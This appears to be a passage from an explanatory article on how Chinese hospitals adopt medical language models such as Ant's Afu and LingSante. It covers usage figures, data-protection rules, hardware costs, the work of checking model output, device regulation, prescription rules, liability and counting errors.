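| Rare disease assistant (Peking Union Medical College Hospital) | Diagnosis, including genetic analysis | 419 hospitals | Installations |
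| Heart ultrasound assistant (Beijing Anzhen Hospital) | Reading scans | Over 1,000 institutions | Installations |
| Records system (West China Hospital) | Drafting records | Over 1.1 million records in 2025 | Output |
| Future Doctor | Online consultations | 2.3 million services in a year | Output |

Only the last two rows measure how much work the systems do. A health centre that tried Med-Go twice adds as much to the count of installations as one that uses it for every patient. Two of the systems mainly read images, so their spread is weak evidence of demand for language models.

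### Afu and its rivals

Users of Ant's Afu app can ask it health questions or have it explain their check-up results. Ant claimed more than 15 million monthly users when it renamed the app Afu in December 2025. According to 路's *AI医疗赛道挤满互联网大厂* (2026), a column on the business site TMTPost, Ant offered in May 2026 to interpret check-up reports free for 100 million people.

On Afu, more than 2,000 doctors have an "AI avatar", a chatbot presented as a digital version of the doctor. Mao Hongjing, a sleep specialist in Hangzhou, told Economic Daily that he used to see at most 10,000 patients a year, while his avatar had served 3.68 million people in one year (*医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗*, 2026). The two numbers aren't equivalent, since someone who asks the avatar one question may count the same as someone who returns every week.

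Fan Haining, who heads Qinghai University's affiliated hospital, told Economic Daily that herders sometimes ride a motorcycle for more than ten hours in winter to reach his clinic. They can now ask his avatar in the app about minor problems first. This benefits them if the avatar reliably recognises when a problem isn't minor, but the number of users doesn't show whether it does.

Officially, the avatars provide health education and don't diagnose. Since June 2026, an Afu user with a skin problem can ask a doctor from a leading hospital to check the model's answer and add an opinion. That is a better safeguard than a general warning to see a doctor, but the user has to request it, and someone the app has wrongly reassured is less likely to do so.

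Afu's competitors rely on apps that people already use. ByteDance sends people who search for health topics on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to its own AI doctor, Xiaohe. Tencent works through WeChat, where most large hospitals already take bookings and show test results. People who reach an AI health tool this way have probably never seen a benchmark score.

### Why hospitals choose one model over another

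The American models that top many comparisons aren't a practical option for most Chinese hospitals. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT or its API in mainland China, and it began blocking traffic from there in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't serve China either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. Some researchers have found a way around such limits, as the PreA trial in Guilin and Gansu ran on an OpenAI model. But a hospital would be taking a considerable risk if its outpatient department depended on a service that the supplier doesn't support in China.

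These bans cover the companies' online services, but a Chinese hospital can still download an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or Google's MedGemma. Its realistic options are therefore American open-weight models, Chinese open-weight models and Chinese online services. For a hospital choosing among these, a comparison of LingSante with gpt-oss-120b would be more useful than one with GPT-6 Astra.

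Rules on patient data are another reason to stay with a domestic or local system. China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) classes medical information as sensitive. An organisation may process it only for a specific and necessary purpose, and generally needs the patient's separate consent. Health ministry regulations from 2014 prohibit health institutions from storing population health data on servers abroad. Rules from 2024 require an organisation to pass a government security assessment before it sends sensitive data about 10,000 or more people abroad within a year, and a large Chinese hospital can see that many patients in a day.

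Running an open-weight model on site makes it easier to comply with data rules, and at least 37 of the 58 installations in the DeepSeek review worked this way. A Chinese cloud service would also keep the data in the country, but another company would handle it. A hospital that runs a model on site still has to control which staff can see the records and decide whether patients' consent to treatment covers using their records to train a model.

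DeepSeek's own app stores data on servers in China, which is a problem for hospitals in other countries. Like Chinese hospitals, they can avoid sending data abroad by running the open weights themselves.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that social media attention in 2025 also pressured hospitals to adopt DeepSeek quickly to avoid looking backward. They don't test this explanation, but it would fit the speed of adoption and the lack of detail about testing. DeepSeek-R1 would have suited a hospital that mainly wanted to announce an AI system, because in February 2025 it was well known, free and easy to install.

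### What it takes to run LingSante

The larger of LingSante's two versions is built on Ling-3.1-flash, a general model whose weights take up about 534 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. Ant reduced this to 292 GB by storing most of the parameters in 4 bits instead of 8, according to the news site Ifeng's *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026). This halves the number of data-centre processors needed to run the model locally, from eight to four.

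Ant also published a compressed version of the medical model. The company recommends running this version on four H20-3e processors, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market (Local Model Watch, *医疗特化MoEモデル「LingSante-3.1-flash-MXFP4」公開。SGLangで動作*, 2026).

| Version | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware Ant recommends or suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingSante-3.1-flash | 560bn | About 534 GB, going by the general model | Eight data-centre processors |
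| LingSante-3.1-flash, compressed | 560bn | About 292 GB, going by the general model | Four data-centre processors |
| LingSante-3.1-air-VL | 124bn | About 124 GB at 8 bits, 62 GB at 4 bits | A laptop or small dedicated computer |

Besides fitting the model into memory, a hospital may need to serve many users at once. In Ant's test, the general model handled about 1.36 requests a second on four processors, with an average of 8,500 tokens of input and 800 of output. If 2,000 hospital staff each sent a request of that size every five minutes during the morning peak, the hospital would receive 6.7 requests a second and need five sets of four processors. Most of those 20 processors would be idle at night.

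Local Model Watch reports that the benchmark scores on the compressed version's model card belong to the original model, and that Ant warns users that compression can change the model's answers, reasoning and choice of tools. A hospital that buys four processors to run the compressed version because of LingSante's HealthBench Professional score would therefore be relying on a score measured on the original model. The difference in performance may be small, but the hospital would have to test the compressed version to find out.

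The smaller model is much cheaper to run, but a doctor would probably still need an expensive laptop with unusually large memory. Gu Jinjie, the chief technology officer of Ant's health business, told Yicai that an ordinary laptop could run it, but at 4 bits per parameter the weights alone would need about 62 GB of memory, and most laptops have 16 or 32 GB. According to Local Model Watch, the 8-bit version of Ant's previous medical model, which is the same size, needs about 144 GB. A laptop with enough memory could generate text at a reasonable speed because few of the model's parameters are active for each token.

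### Checking, long answers and idle machines

Chen's first concern is who checks the model's output. Hospitals protect patients by having several people check the same decision, such as when a pharmacist reviews a doctor's prescription. If a hospital keeps all these checks and adds a model, somebody has to review the model's work too, which may add to the staff's workload. If it drops a check to save time, it loses a chance to catch mistakes, including the model's.

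Very long answers, which Chen considers useless in a clinic, are even harder to check. He said that researchers running a trial nevertheless want a model's answer to be as complete as possible. A doctor reading 400 characters a minute would need more than 12 minutes to read a 5,000-character answer, nearly three times as long as the average consultation without the chatbot in the PreA trial.

Automatic record-writing can miss what doctors know but don't say. Chen gave the example of looking at a CT report and suspecting lung cancer. He wouldn't normally say so aloud, so software that uses only the conversation can't include it in the record. To get an accurate record, he would have to talk differently, and he said some doctors adapt and others don't. Connecting the model to the hospital's records would give it the report, but not the doctor's suspicion. A doctor may also have good reason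 not to mention cancer in front of the patient before the diagnosis is clear.

Hospitals also lack computing power. Chen doubts that many could support several thousand staff using a large model at peak times, and thinks they may have to start with smaller models. Many hospitals bought "all-in-one" AI machines, servers sold with a model already installed, but Gu said a large share of these ended up idle because the models were too big and too expensive to run.

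Gu had a commercial interest in this explanation because Ant was launching a smaller, cheaper model that day. He gave no figure for the idle machines. A machine could also be idle because it isn't connected to the records system, or because the doctors who tried it didn't find it useful. A cheaper model would solve neither of these problems. A hospital could look for the cause by comparing how many staff tried the machine with how many still used it three months later, and asking those who stopped why they did.

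### Medical devices, prescriptions and liability

Whether medical software needs approval as a medical device in China depends largely on the data it works with. Guidelines that the National Medical Products Administration issued in 2021 treat software as a device if its core function is to analyse data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. They exclude software that works with other information, such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms or the written conclusions of test reports. A program that marks bleeding on a CT scan is therefore a device, while a chatbot that discusses a headache or explains the radiologist's conclusion usually isn't. Device software that helps doctors make decisions, for instance by judging whether a lesion is malignant, falls into Class III, which has the strictest requirements, if its algorithm isn't yet well established.

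Ant says that neither LingSante model is a medical device. According to Local Model Watch, the card for the compressed version also rules out using its output as the sole basis for diagnosis, prescribing or treatment. inclusionAI attached a similar warning to its previous medical model and required qualified human review for high-stakes use. These are the developer's statements of intended use, and a regulator could disagree about a particular product. The question is most likely to arise with air-VL, because inclusionAI lists medical imaging reports among its intended uses. A hospital that used it to read scans would be using it for a purpose that the guidelines treat as that of a medical device.

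In 2022 the National Health Commission issued trial rules for online consultations, under which AI software may not impersonate or replace the doctor. The doctor must write the prescription personally, and AI may not generate it automatically. Economic Daily still described this ban as current in November 2026. A model can suggest a medicine, but the rule works only if the doctor really considers the suggestion, and the prescription doesn't show whether that happened.

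Liability is less settled. Under China's Civil Code, a patient harmed through the fault of a hospital or its staff can claim compensation from the hospital. If a defective medical device caused the harm, the patient can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital. If the harm came from software that doesn't count as a device, the patient has no such clear claim against its maker. If a doctor missed a heart attack by following LingSante's advice, the patient could sue the hospital, but the hospital would struggle to recover the money from Ant, because the model's MIT licence disclaims liability and its model card warns against relying on the output.

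Economic Daily reports that Chinese law has no detailed rules for dividing responsibility between the doctor, the hospital and the technology company. Some companies assign it themselves. Future Doctor told Yang that its doctors check all AI output and bear the final responsibility. This protects the company but is hard on a doctor who has to approve hundreds of answers a day.

In the United States, by contrast, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a device if it doesn't analyse images and lets them review the basis for its advice, but software that manages a patient's treatment directly usually can't. On 23 December 2025 the FDA, the American regulator, cleared a diabetes management program from UpDoc, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026). *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm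 McGuireWoods, describes it as the first cleared medical software with a language model that communicates with patients. The firm expects clinical AI to remain a support tool for clinicians, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine. In both countries, a general chatbot can discuss symptoms without device approval, but a licensed person is responsible for the treatment.

### Errors in use

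Nobody has published a reliable count of patients harmed by language models in Chinese hospitals. In the DeepSeek review, hospitals named potential risks, mostly hallucination, for only five of the 58 installations. None of the 27 research papers in the review tested a model as installed in a hospital. One hospital, Fudan University's children's hospital, said it was monitoring DeepSeek's use in clinical decisions but gave no details.

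When a doctor corrects a model's draft record, the system can store both versions, and hospitals could compare them to learn what the model got wrong. The company behind Zijing AI Hospital, a Tsinghua University project being tested in nine hospitals, tracks how often doctors accept or edit its models' output. It told Economic Daily that the results were good after several hundred cases, but that it needed much more clinical data to confirm them.

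However, edits reveal only the errors that doctors notice. In the MedBench study, a model wrote that a baby had no notable past illnesses, although nobody had mentioned the baby's medical history, and the sentence looked normal. To find mistakes like that, a second doctor would have to compare a large random sample of signed records with recordings of the consultations. If the doctor checked 300 records and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. At West China Hospital's 2025 volume, that would be 11,000 records a year.
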